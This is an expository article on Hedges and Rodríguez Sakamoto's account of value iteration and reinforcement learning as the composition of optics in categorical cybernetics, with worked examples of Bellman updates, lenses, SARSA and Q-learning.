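# Value iteration and reinforcement learning as composition of optics: the work of Jules Hedges and Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto

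## Markov decision processes, Bellman updates and optics

Dynamic programming is a family of methods for choosing good actions over many steps when one knows what each action will lead to. Reinforcement learning has the same aim, but the learner has to find out what actions lead to by trying them. Both work by forecasting future reward and correcting the forecasts step by step. Jules Hedges and Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto, of the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, have shown that correcting a forecast in this way has the same form as attaching one two-way process to another. The attached process runs forwards from the present state to the next, then backwards, turning the value of the next state into a value for the present one. In category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose, such a two-way process is called an optic.

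The idea dates from around 2016, when Hedges discussed it with Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn, two co-authors on open games. An open game is a piece of a game that can be joined to others, with moves passing forwards between pieces and payoffs passing back. Hedges planned to include the idea in a paper on open games but cut it, partly for lack of space. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto explain in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (2022) that it also seemed "quite uninteresting" until optics offered a way to handle random transitions. They gave a talk under the same title in Glasgow on 21 July 2022, and the paper appeared the next year in the conference proceedings, Master and Lewis's *Fifth International Conference on Applied Category Theory* (2023). Their sequel, *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024), extends the account to algorithms that learn from samples. It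 appeared in September 2025 in the proceedings of the 2024 Oxford conference, *Proceedings Seventh International Conference on Applied Category Theory 2024*, where Johnson and Myers (2025) report 72 submissions and 16 published papers. Rodríguez Sakamoto's doctoral thesis, *Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning* (2025), followed a month later and reworks both papers. Hedges and Neil Ghani supervised it.

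### Forecasts and their correction

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function f and a reward function U. Taking action a in state s leads to the state f(s, a) and earns a numerical reward U(s, a). The transition may be random, in which case f gives a probability for each possible next state. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state s. The action depends only on the present state, not on earlier ones, which is what "Markov" refers to.

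A policy and a starting state s₀ together produce a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with a reward at every step. To turn the infinite list of rewards into one number, one multiplies each by a power of a discount factor γ, a fixed number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less:

V_π(s₀) = U(s₀, π(s₀)) + γU(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ²U(s₂, π(s₂)) + …

This is the true value of the policy π from s₀. A value function V is any estimate of such totals, one number per state, and it may be badly wrong. What makes it possible to correct a bad one is that the sum nests:

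V_π(s₀) = U(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ( U(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ( U(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ))

Everything inside the first large bracket is the value of s₁. So the value of a state is one reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming uses this relation as an instruction, in two versions. The first is value improvement, which holds the policy fixed and replaces V by

V′(s) = U(s, π(s)) + γV(f(s, π(s))).

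The second, policy improvement, holds V fixed and replaces the policy. In each state s, the new policy π′ picks the action a for which

U(s, a) + γV(f(s, a))

is largest. (If two actions tie, any fixed rule for choosing between them will do.) With random transitions, both updates use the average over the possible next states.

In a small example, a machine is either good or worn, and each day its owner either runs it or repairs it. Running the machine earns 6 if it is good and 1 if it is worn, and leaves it worn in both cases. Repairing it earns nothing and leaves it good. If γ is ½ and the owner always runs the machine, the true value of the worn state is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the true value of the good state is 6 + ½ × 2 = 7.

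Suppose the owner starts by guessing that both states are worth 10. One value improvement gives 6 + ½ × 10 = 11 for the good state and 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 for the worn one. The estimate for the good state is now 4 too high instead of 3, but the larger of the two errors has fallen from 8 to 4. Another round gives 9 and 4, each 2 too high. "Improvement" here means that V moves towards the true value of the current policy, however poor that policy may be.

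The halving is an instance of a general result. When two value functions V and W are updated under the same policy, the rewards cancel in the difference, leaving γ times the average difference between V and W over the possible next states. An average cannot exceed the largest of the differences, so the largest difference after the update is at most γ times the largest difference before it. If W is the true value function, which the update leaves unchanged, then each update multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, and the error converges to zero from any starting guess. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* states this result for finitely many states and γ strictly between 0 and 1.

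The speed depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.9 the bound guarantees an error below one per cent of the original after 44 rounds, while at γ = 0.99 it takes 459. With infinitely many states, the discounted sum needs a further condition to be well defined, and Rodríguez Sakamoto requires the rewards to be bounded. All of this predates the use of optics, and Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto cite a 1967 paper by Eric Denardo for the contraction argument.

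Value improvement alone never changes what the owner does, so it has to be combined with policy improvement, and there are two classical ways to do this. Policy iteration repeats value improvement until the values settle, and only then improves the policy. For the owner who always runs the machine, the values settle at 7 in the good state and 2 in the worn one. Policy improvement then compares the actions in each state. In the worn state, running is worth 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 and repairing is worth ½ × 7 = 3.5, so the new policy repairs. In the good state, running is still better, at 7 against 3.5. Evaluating the new policy gives 8 for the good state and 4 for the worn one. A further policy improvement changes nothing, so the policy is optimal.

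Value iteration doesn't wait for the values to settle. It alternates one policy improvement with one value improvement, which amounts to the single rule

V′(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of U(s, a) + γV(f(s, a)).

Value iteration starts with a value of zero for both states, so the first round compares only immediate rewards. Running the machine is the better choice in both states, which gives values of 6 and 1. In the second round, repairing a worn machine is worth ½ × 6 = 3 and running it only 1.5, so the policy switches to repair and the values become 6.5 and 3. This policy is already optimal, although the values are still below their limits of 8 and 4. Policy iteration, by contrast, had to evaluate the bad policy fully before replacing it. Both methods reach the optimal policy in the finite case, and the thesis also covers intermediate schemes that update only some of the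 states at each step.

### Lenses

In both updates, information travels forwards from s to the next state, and the value found there travels back to revise the value of s. The slides for the Glasgow talk label the forward direction "simulate: look into the future" and the backward one "update our values". Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto need a little category theory to say exactly what kind of object this two-way process is.

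A category consists of objects and morphisms, or arrows, from one object to another. When one arrow ends where a second begins, the two have a composite arrow from the start of the first to the end of the second. Composition is associative, so the grouping of a chain of arrows makes no difference, and every object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. For example, sets form a category with functions as the arrows. Arrows need not be functions, and in what follows each arrow is a two-way process.

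The simplest two-way process is a lens. Its objects are pairs of sets (X, X′), where X holds what travels forwards and X′ what travels back. A lens from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) consists of two functions:

- a forward function p from X to Y;
- a backward function p* from X × Y′ to X′.

The backward function receives both the response from Y′ and the original input from X. Lenses come from work on data structures, where p might extract the address from a customer's record. p* might then take the old record and a corrected address and return the corrected record. It needs the old record to preserve the customer's other details, such as their name.

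Now take a second lens from (Y, Y′) to (Z, Z′), with forward function q and backward function q*. The composite works like this:

1. Start with x and compute y = p(x).
2. Compute z = q(y) and pass it to whatever lies beyond.
3. Receive a response z′ from there.
4. Feed z′ to the second lens together with its own input, which gives y′ = q*(y, z′).
5. Feed y′ to the first lens together with x, which gives x′ = p*(x, y′).

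The composite is also a lens, from (X, X′) to (Z, Z′). Its forward function sends x to q(p(x)), and its backward function sends x and z′ to p*(x, q*(p(x), z′)). The forward functions therefore run in order and the backward functions in reverse order.

The chain rule follows this pattern. Let p and q both square their input, and let each backward function multiply the response by the derivative at the stored input, so that p*(x, y′) = 2xy′ and q*(y, z′) = 2yz′. Starting from x = 3, the forward pass gives 9 and then 81. If the response sent back is 1, the second lens returns 2 × 9 × 1 = 18, and the first returns 2 × 3 × 18 = 108, which is the derivative of x⁴ at 3. Neural networks learn by the same procedure on a much larger scale, called backpropagation. Hedges's CyberCat Institute post *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* calls it the best-known process of this kind.

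### Random processes and the stored remainder

Lenses are enough for a machine that always wears out when run, but not for one that wears out only sometimes. This is because p(x) appears twice in the formula for the composite, once on the way forwards and once on the way back. Both computations give the same answer if p is an ordinary function, but if p is random, the second is a fresh draw and may differ from the first.

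Suppose p tosses a fair coin. The second process passes the result forward, and its backward pass returns 1 if the response matches the toss and 0 if not. If the response repeats the result it receives, it should match every time. But if the backward pass tosses the coin again to recover p(x), the response matches only half the time, because it is compared with the new toss instead of the one it repeated.

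The remedy is to draw once and store the result. An optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) has a forward pass from X to M⊗Y and a backward pass from M⊗Y′ to X′, where M⊗Y stands for "something in M together with something in Y". The object M, called the residual, holds what the forward pass stores for the backward pass. In a random process, the forward pass produces the stored and visible parts jointly, so they can be correlated. In the coin example, they are copies of the same toss. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*, describe the residual as playing the role of memory.

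Optics compose like lenses, except that the composite keeps the residuals of both optics. The first optic's forward pass turns x into a residual m and an output y, and the second's turns y into a residual n and an output z. The second optic's backward pass then combines z′ with n to give y′, and the first's combines y′ with m to give x′. The composite optic therefore has the residual M⊗N, and no step has to be run twice.

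An optic could store x and square it on the backward pass, or square x first and store the result. Both behave the same from the outside, so the definition counts them as the same optic. This also explains why lenses are a special case of optics. With ordinary functions on sets, anything the forward pass stores is computed from x, so it can store x instead and let the backward pass do the computation. Every optic between sets is therefore equivalent to a lens. This fails for random processes, because x does not determine the outcome of the random draw.

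For Markov decision processes, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto use mixed optics, in which the two passes belong to different categories. The forward pass is a random process that moves between states. The backward pass works with expected rewards, so it belongs to a category whose functions preserve averages. The optic they build this way for a given policy performs value improvement.

This work is part of a wider programme called categorical cybernetics, a name Hedges proposed in 2019. The programme studies two-way processes controlled from outside. It models them as parametrised optics, which are optics with an extra input for the controller's setting, such as a neural network's weights or a player's strategy. Besides control and reinforcement learning, its uses include deep learning, Bayesian inference and game theory. The backward pass carries derivatives in deep learning, revises beliefs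 after an observation in Bayesian inference, and returns payoffs to the players in game theory.

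## Value iteration as a composition of optics

Value improvement turns one value function into another, whereas an optic sends a state forwards and a number back. To connect the two, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto treat the value function as an optic that sits at the end of a chain and passes nothing on.

Here ℝ is the set of real numbers, 1 is a set with a single element, and I is the trivial object (1, 1). A lens from (S, ℝ) to I has a forward function from S to 1 and a backward function from S × 1 to ℝ. There is only one function from S to 1, and S × 1 is equivalent to S, so the lens amounts to a function from S to ℝ. This is exactly a value function, which gives each state an estimated value.

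### From a policy to the optic B(π)

The decision process gives an optic from (S × A, ℝ) to (S, ℝ). Its forward pass maps a state s and an action a to the next state f(s, a), and stores s and a for the backward pass. The backward pass receives a number r as the value of the next state and returns U(s, a) + γr. The optic takes the action as an input along with the state, rather than choosing it.

A policy π gives an optic from (S, ℝ) to (S × A, ℝ). Its forward pass attaches the action π(s) to the state s, and its backward pass returns the real number r unchanged. The process optic starts from (S × A, ℝ), so the two compose to give the value improvement optic B(π). In the table, the arrow ↦ means "goes to".

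| Optic | Source and target | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | (S, ℝ) to (S × A, ℝ) | s ↦ (s, π(s)) | r ↦ r |
| Decision process | (S × A, ℝ) to (S, ℝ) | (s, a) ↦ f(s, a) | r ↦ U(s, a) + γr |
| Composite B(π) | (S, ℝ) to (S, ℝ) | s ↦ f(s, π(s)) | r ↦ U(s, π(s)) + γr |
| Value function V | (S, ℝ) to I | s ↦ the single element | returns V(s) |

Now attach V after B(π). The state s goes forwards to f(s, π(s)), V returns the value of that state, and the backward pass of B(π) turns it into

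U(s, π(s)) + γV(f(s, π(s))).

This is exactly the improved value V′(s). The composite runs from (S, ℝ) to I, so it is again a value function and can be precomposed with B(π) again.

That last property depends on the choice of interface. David Jaz Myers had already described decision processes as lenses, but with the policy on the outside of the lens, where it connects to the system. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto put the value function on the outside instead, which lets one time step follow another by composition. They compare the two designs in their Glasgow slides.

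### The continuation functor

So far V has been a fixed piece at the end of a chain. The Bellman operator of π is a function that accepts any V and returns the improved one, and to get from the optic B(π) to this function one needs the continuation functor K. In programming, a continuation is the rest of a computation after the current step. For a lens from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′), it is a function k from Y to Y′, giving a response to every possible output of the lens. Hedges (2017), in *Morphisms of open games*, defined K for lenses. Given a lens with forward function p and backward function p*, K produces a function that turns each continuation k into a function from X to X′, namely

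x ↦ p*(x, k(p(x))).

In words: run the lens forwards, let k respond, and run the lens backwards. If the lens is B(π) and the continuation is V, the formula gives the improved value function once more. Hence

K(B(π)) = the Bellman operator of π,

which is Proposition 3.4.1 in Rodríguez Sakamoto's thesis. The proof takes two lines, since the optics were designed to make it true.

The identity is still informative, because K yields only a small class of the functions that turn value functions into value functions. When K is applied to a lens, the new value at s depends only on s and on the old value at a single state, p(s). An operator that replaces every V(s) with the maximum of V over S does not have this form unless S has only one state.

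The lens runs from the present state to the next one, but K turns it into an operator that takes a function on next states to a function on present states. For a composite of two lenses, K applies the later lens's operator first. Composing B(π) with itself and then applying K therefore gives the same result as applying the Bellman operator twice, and one can build the two-step process before choosing V.

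### Three states in a row

A small example has three states 0, 1 and 2 in a row, with γ = 0.9. State 0 is absorbing, which means that an agent there stays and earns nothing. Moving from 1 to 0 earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The policy is to go left, and V starts at 0 everywhere.

Attaching one copy of B(π) gives:

- state 0: 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0
- state 1: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- state 2: 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

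With a second copy in front, states 0 and 1 keep their values, and the reward's effect reaches one state further, giving state 2 the value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The values (0, 1, 0.9) are the true values of the policy, so further copies change nothing.

The two-step composite can also be written out as a single optic. Let s₀ be the starting state and s₁ the one after it, and write U(s₀) for U(s₀, π(s₀)). The later copy of B(π) receives r and returns U(s₁) + γr. The earlier copy receives that number and returns

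U(s₀) + γ(U(s₁) + γr) = U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²r.

So the backward pass of the composite adds two discounted rewards to the twice-discounted value of the final state. From state 2, it sends r to 0.9 + 0.81r. With V = 0, this gives the 0.9 found above. If the initial guess were 10 for every state, the same optic would give 0.9 + 8.1 = 9, and the values for the three states would be (8.1, 9.1, 9). Each is 8.1 too high, which is the original error of 10 multiplied by γ². With n copies the factor is γⁿ, so the contraction property of value improvement appears as a coefficient of r that shrinks as n grows.

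Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto use a larger example of the same sort, a 4×4 grid in which an agent moves up, down, left or right and the top left corner carries a reward of 1. They start from a policy of always going up. Policy iteration first fills in the leftmost column with the values 1, γ, γ² and γ³ before changing the policy, while value iteration spreads the values diagonally across the grid. The printed values are right only if the corner is terminal, meaning that the process ends there. If the agent could stay in the corner and collect the reward at every step, the corner's value would be 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, not the 1 shown in the grids. According to the caption in the thesis, value iteration converges after three rounds, which also can't be right for the whole grid, because the opposite corner is six moves away and its value stays 0 until the sixth round.

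### Random transitions

Suppose next that going left from state 2 succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. If the current values are (0, 1, 0), the improved value of state 2 is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72.

Cases like this require the mixed optics introduced earlier. Their forward category is **Mark**, whose arrows assign to each input a probability distribution over finitely many outcomes. Their backward category is **Conv**, whose arrows are functions that preserve averages. The residual holds the state and action, in general as a joint distribution, and the backward pass returns γr plus the average of U under that distribution.

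The function r ↦ U(s, a) + γr preserves averages, so averaging over the next states before or after applying it gives the same result. In the example, averaging first gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and averaging afterwards gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. **Conv** excludes functions that don't preserve averages, such as squaring. If the backward pass squared its input, the average of the squares would be 0.8, but the square of the average would be 0.64.

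*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* uses a slightly different optic. The forward pass draws the reward together with the next state and stores the reward, and the backward pass returns the average reward plus γ times the incoming value. This suits processes in which the reward depends on the next state. Both versions give the same Bellman operator, because the reward affects the operator only through its average.

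Some other ways of summarising uncertainty besides expected value also permit this step-by-step calculation. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give two conditions for such a summary. Summarising two random steps together must give the same answer as summarising them one after the other, and a reward that is already certain must separate from the uncertain remainder. Both expected value and the expression (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)] meet these conditions, where E is the expected value, Z is the uncertain total and β represents the attitude to risk. The mixed optics of Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, as they stand, cover only expected value.

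Changing the two categories gives other kinds of decision process. For a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, the state is four real numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pendulum's angle and angular speed), the action is a force on the cart, and both passes are smooth functions. In the savings problem, a person with an uncertain income decides how much to spend now and how much to save, and the forward pass is a linear rule for the bank balance with normally distributed noise added.

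### Why policy improvement is not an optic

All of this holds the policy fixed, but value iteration also needs policy improvement. For this step in the 2022 paper, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto attach V to the process optic without a policy in front, which gives a function that assigns a value to every state-action pair. They then choose the action with the largest value for each state, an operation usually written argmax. They apply the argmax to the result of the composition, so it isn't part of the composition itself.

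The paper left open whether any optic could give policy improvement. Its sequel, *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, calls this "an ambiguous point" and answers that no such optic exists. This answer is Proposition 3.4.2 in Rodríguez Sakamoto's thesis. Policy improvement turns a function from S to ℝ into a function from S to A, so the optic would have to run from (S, A) to (S, ℝ). The proposition states that applying K to such an optic never gives policy improvement.

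The argument uses diagrams. Rodríguez Sakamoto's drawing of the function that K produces from a general optic uses currying once. Currying turns a function of two inputs into a function whose output is another function. The drawing of policy improvement uses it twice, once to gather the values of all the actions into a single function, so that argmax can compare them, and once to assemble the chosen actions into a policy. A possible objection is that a different drawing of the same function might use currying only once.

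A more elementary argument removes that worry, at least for deterministic processes. By the formula for K, the output at s depends on V at only one state, p(s). Now suppose the three-state example has a second action, going right. From state 1, going left is worth 1 + 0.9V(0) and going right is worth 0.9V(2). If V(0) and V(2) are both 0, left is better. If V(2) rises to 2, right is better, at 1.8 against 1. If V(0) then rises to 2 as well, left is better again, at 2.8 against 1.8. The better action therefore depends on both V(0) and V(2), but a lens's output at state 1 can depend on only one of them.

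The same reasoning applies whenever two actions lead from some state to different next states. Raising the value of one of those next states far enough makes an action leading there the best choice, and lowering it far enough makes some other action best, so the choice depends on V at both next states. The exceptions are processes in which all the actions available in any given state lead to the same next state, such as those with a single action or a single state. V then doesn't affect the choice, so a lens that ignores the returning value is enough. The thesis states the proposition without these exceptions, which matter little in practice.

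The proposition applies only to optics that send out one next state and receive one value. A lens could instead send out a list containing the next state for every action and receive a list of values in return. Such a lens can perform the comparison because its backward function receives all the values at once. But its continuation is a function that applies V to every entry of the list, so V must be copied before the lens can use it. The lens also returns an action where B(π) would return a number, so it doesn't fit into the chain of value improvements.

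Allowing random transitions doesn't make policy improvement an optic either. With mixed optics, the improved value at s can depend on V at many next states, but the backward pass in **Conv** can only average those values, using weights the forward pass has already fixed. It can't take a maximum, which policy improvement requires. Rosas and colleagues point out that the value iteration update uses both operations, an average over next states and a maximum over actions. They treat these as two ends of one scale, since the expression with β above approaches the average as β goes to 0 and the maximum as β grows.

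Hedges had met the same division in game theory. Hedges defines an open game as having a lens for every strategy profile and a separately specified best response relation, which determines which changes of strategy are good replies. That relation depends on the whole continuation, as a choice between actions must. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) likewise defines argmax as a function that takes an entire function as input and returns the set of points where that function is largest.

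### What is composed in value iteration

Two rounds of value iteration give the chain

(S, ℝ) —B(π₂)→ (S, ℝ) —B(π₁)→ (S, ℝ) —V→ I.

Each policy in the composition is the best one for the value function to its right. Thus π₁ is best for V, and π₂ is best for the value function formed by composing B(π₁) with V. Each iteration adds a new optic at the front, so the policy computed last acts first when the process runs.

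The three-state example shows why nobody can write this chain down in advance. Suppose that going right from state 2 leaves the agent there, and that ties go to the right. With V = 0, both actions in state 2 are worth 0, so π₁ goes right there. In state 1 it goes left, for the reward. Composing gives the values (0, 1, 0). Going left from state 2 is now better, at 0.9 against 0, so π₂ goes left and the next composition gives (0, 1, 0.9). From state 2, the finished chain follows π₂ to state 1 and then π₁ to state 0, collecting the reward on the second move. In general, the chain of n optics gives the best total obtainable in n steps, with V as the value of the final state.

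Describing value iteration as optic composition is accurate for the chain once the policies are known, but the algorithm also has to find the policies, which it does between compositions. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto use the more exact slogan that value *improvement* is optic precomposition, or composition in front. They describe the full algorithm as a process acting on pairs (π, V), in which one kind of step composes optics and the other applies argmax. In the savings problem, the rule that nobody can spend more than they have would break the linear form of the model, so they impose it on the argmax, which lies outside the category and needn't respect that form.

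For a fixed policy and a deterministic process, finding the value of one state after n compositions takes n steps forwards and n steps back along the chain. Value iteration has to compare actions at every stage, and if it recomputed everything from the chain each time, two actions and 20 rounds would mean following about a million paths. Dynamic programming avoids this by storing the value of every state after each round, which takes 120 evaluations in all for three states and two actions. The stored table is the same optic as the chain it replaces. The Glasgow slides label this storage step in the diagram "memoization", the programmer's term for saving results to reuse.

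## Learning from samples: SARSA, Q-learning and deep reinforcement learning

Dynamic programming uses the transition function f and the reward function U to fill in its table. In reinforcement learning the agent is given neither. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto tried to extend their optics to this case at the end of the 2022 paper, but only partly succeeded.

They began with the Q-function, which estimates the discounted total reward for each pair of a state and a first action. Under the best policy, the machine from the first example is worth 8 when good and 4 when worn. The owner can't use those two numbers to decide whether to run or repair a worn machine without also knowing what each action leads to. The Q-function has four numbers, one for each action in each state. Running the machine is worth 8 in the good state and 3 in the worn one, and repairing it is worth 4 in both. The owner can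 choose the action with the larger number in each state without knowing f or U.

Q-functions fit into a chain of optics if the process optic comes first and the policy optic second. The composite runs from (S × A, ℝ) to itself, and attaching Q to it gives U(s, a) + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where s′ = f(s, a). This still requires f and U. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan described in 1992, uses an observed reward and next state instead. In their 2022 paper, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto could write this only as a formula outside the optics. They conceded that the algorithm treats Q "as a mere function", and hoped that parametrised optics would help, an approach they try in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*.

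### Targets, and the policy they evaluate

Methods that store Q as a table share one update rule. After taking action a in state s, the agent computes a target G and moves the entry for (s, a) part of the way towards it:

Q′(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + αG.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. All other entries stay as they are.

The methods differ in how they compute G. Monte Carlo methods wait until the end of an episode and add up the discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so the target contains no estimates. Temporal difference methods stop after one or a few steps and use the current Q to estimate the remaining return. Updating an estimate from other estimates is called bootstrapping. Dynamic programming also bootstraps, but it computes its averages from f instead of sampling.

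SARSA is a one-step temporal difference method, named after the sample it uses, (s, a, r, s′, a′). Its target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state. Q-learning uses the target r + γ max Q(s′, ·), where the maximum is the value of the best action in s′ according to the current table, whether or not the agent takes that action.

Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and r = 0, and the current entry Q(s, a) is 0.4. In the next state the agent takes an action worth 0.2, although another action there is worth 1. The two methods then give:

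- SARSA: the target is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the new entry is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.29.
- Q-learning: the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the new entry is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

So the same experience lowers the estimate under SARSA and raises it under Q-learning. Both estimates can be right because they are for different policies. An agent that is still learning usually follows an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. SARSA is on-policy: it evaluates the policy the agent follows, including the random actions. Q-learning is off-policy: it evaluates the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, while the agent follows a different one.

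Expected SARSA connects SARSA and Q-learning by replacing the value of the next action with the average value of the possible next actions under a chosen target policy. If the two actions above are the only ones and the target policy is ε-greedy with ε = 0.2, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 and the new entry is 0.614. With ε = 0, the target policy is greedy and the new entry is 0.65, as in Q-learning.

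The difference can affect what the agent learns to do. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) reproduce the cliff-walking example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1 and falling gives −100. Q-learning finds the shortest path, along the edge, which is best for an agent that never moves at random. But during training the agent sometimes moves at random and falls. SARSA takes those falls into account and settles on a longer path away from the edge, which gives more reward per episode while the agent is still exploring.

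### From a sample to a change in the table

The 2024 construction begins with a lens for SARSA that takes the sample as an extra input. The lens runs from (1, S × A × ℝ) to (S × A, ℝ). Given the sample (s, a, r, s′, a′), its forward pass outputs (s′, a′). Its backward pass receives a value v for that pair and returns (s, a, r + γv), where (s, a) is the entry to update and r + γv is its target. The arithmetic is the same as in B(π), but the next state and the reward come from the sample, so the lens contains neither f nor U.

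The next step is to apply the continuation functor K, with Q as the continuation that supplies v. The result is a function that takes a sample and a Q-function and returns

(s, a, r + γQ(s′, a′)).

In the example this is (s, a, 0.18), an instruction for changing one entry. A separate rule then writes the new table. The paper explains that an operator which updates one entry at a time does not factor directly through K, because the new entry depends on two old ones, Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a′), whereas a function that K produces from a lens can read Q only once for each output.

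A single lens can do the whole update only when the learning rate α is 1. The old value of Q(s, a) then drops out, and the lens sends (s, a) to (s′, a′) and every other pair to itself. For smaller α, the update must be split into a change and a rule for applying it. Deep reinforcement learning needs this split anyway, because its change is a gradient.

The paper doesn't define these sample-dependent operators in general, and offers SARSA as a "definition by example". Rodríguez Sakamoto gives a general definition in Definition 5.4.1 of the thesis. An empirical Bellman operator takes a sample and a Q-function and returns a tangent vector, a direction in which to move the whole Q-table. Each sample determines one component of this vector, so with three states and two actions, determining the full vector requires samples for all six state-action pairs.

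The thesis uses "target" and "Bellman error" for the same component, but its definition requires the error, which gives the direction in which to change the estimate. In the SARSA example, the current estimate is 0.4 and the target is 0.18, so the error, the target minus the estimate, is −0.22. Adding half of the error to the estimate gives the correct value, 0.29, but adding half of the target gives 0.49, which is further from the target. Subtracting Q(s, a) from the target fixes the definition, and the rule for writing the new table does this implicitly when it averages the old value with the target.

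### The model lens

The last step of the construction makes this function the backward part of a second lens, the model lens. The forward part of the model lens turns the stored parameters into a policy, for example by reading the ε-greedy policy off a Q-table. The backward part takes the same parameters and a sample, and returns a change to the parameters. In reinforcement learning, "model" usually means a representation of the environment, but here it means any stored parameters together with the rules for using and changing them, so Q-learning has a model lens even though practitioners call it model-free.

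Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto's post *Reinforcement Learning through the Lens of Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) describes the result as lenses in lenses. In the SARSA lens, the sample is an outside input and the Q-function provides the response, while the model lens takes Q as input at the front and returns the sample as the response.

The post calls a Bellman operator "linear" if it evaluates the old function only once. The term comes from logic, where a linear rule uses each input exactly once. SARSA's target is linear in this sense because it uses only one value of Q, Q(s′, a′). Q-learning's target is not linear, because finding the maximum requires Q(s′, ·) at every available action. This target therefore cannot come from a lens of the kind used for SARSA, and enters the model lens as an ordinary function with the right inputs and outputs.

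So Q-learning, the algorithm that exposed the gap in 2022, still has a target that doesn't come from an optic, though the construction gives that target a place inside a larger optic. One can also confine the problem to choosing the best action a* in s′ before applying the SARSA lens. Given the sample (s, a, r, s′, a*), the lens returns exactly the Q-learning target. As in value iteration, the lens uses the value of the best action, but the action is chosen outside it.

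### Closing the loop

A model lens describes one round of learning. Repeating it requires initial parameters and an update rule that turns each change into new parameters. Hedges works out the general theory in the CyberCat Institute post *Iteration with Optics* (2024).

In the simplest form, the data for repeating a process on (X, X′) consist of a starting element x₀ of X and a function i from X′ to X. A continuation k from X to X′ supplies the response in each round. The process then produces the sequence

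x₀, i(k(x₀)), i(k(i(k(x₀)))), …

For example, let X and X′ both be the set of value functions, let k be value improvement for the owner who always runs the machine, and let i leave its input unchanged. If both states start at 10, the sequence is again (10, 10), (11, 6), (9, 4) and so on.

This form has no memory, which learning one entry at a time requires. The change (s, a, 0.18) doesn't contain the other entries, so i could not rebuild the table from it. The general definition therefore adds a set M of memory states. The loop starts from an element of M and an element of X, and the update rule goes from M × X′ to M × X. For SARSA, M is the set of Q-tables. The rule takes the old table and a change, and produces two copies of the new table, one to keep in memory and one to pass to the model lens.

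The simple form is less general than the form with M, even for sets, although Hedges's post presents the two as equivalent. If only one response is possible, a loop that stores a number in M can produce 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but a loop without memory can only produce x₀ followed by the same element for ever. The thesis keeps M throughout.

The iteration functor assigns to each pair (X, X′) all the data of this kind. It also uses each optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) to turn data for the first pair into data for the second. The new starting point is the old one passed forward through the optic. The new update rule runs the optic backwards, applies the old rule and runs the optic forwards again, and anything the optic stores becomes part of the memory. For sets, Rodríguez Sakamoto proves that it doesn't matter where one cuts the loop. Cutting it before the model lens gives a sequence of Q-tables,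 and cutting it after the lens gives the sequence of policies those tables produce.

### Attaching an agent and an environment

The agent is another parametrised optic, with the policy as its extra input. The environment has its own memory, a rule for responding to actions and a rule for supplying the next state. For Q-learning, one round of the complete system goes like this:

1. The forward part of the model lens turns the Q-table into a policy.
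2. The environment supplies a state s, and the agent uses the policy to choose an action a. It keeps a copy of both.
3. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
4. The agent's backward pass joins them to the stored pair, which gives the sample (s, a, r, s′).
5. The backward part of the model lens turns the sample into a change.
6. The update rule writes the new table, and the next round begins.

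SARSA also needs the next action, a′, so its diagram contains two copies of the agent with the same policy. Alternatively, the model lens can draw a′ from that policy. In the Q-learning diagram, the model lens contains a second, greedy policy that the agent never receives. This is how the diagrams distinguish on-policy from off-policy learning.

When transitions are random, the samples are random too. In Proposition 5.5.2 of the thesis, composing the Q-learning agent with the environment gives a joint distribution over the sample and the environment's memory. The distribution has to be joint because the action affects both what the agent observes and what the environment does next.

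### From tables to neural networks

A table becomes impractical when there are too many states, for instance when each state is an image. Deep Q-networks, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013, replace it with a neural network whose weights θ determine a function Q_θ. To see how the update carries over, consider the loss (Q(s, a) − G)², which measures how far the estimate is from its target. If one holds G fixed, the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) is 2(Q(s, a) − G). Subtracting α/2 times this derivative gives

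Q(s, a) − α(Q(s, a) − G) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + αG,

which is the table update again. With the Q-learning numbers, the derivative is 2 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −1, and subtracting 0.25 × (−1) from 0.4 gives 0.65. Practitioners call this a semi-gradient, since G also depends on Q but the calculation ignores that dependence.

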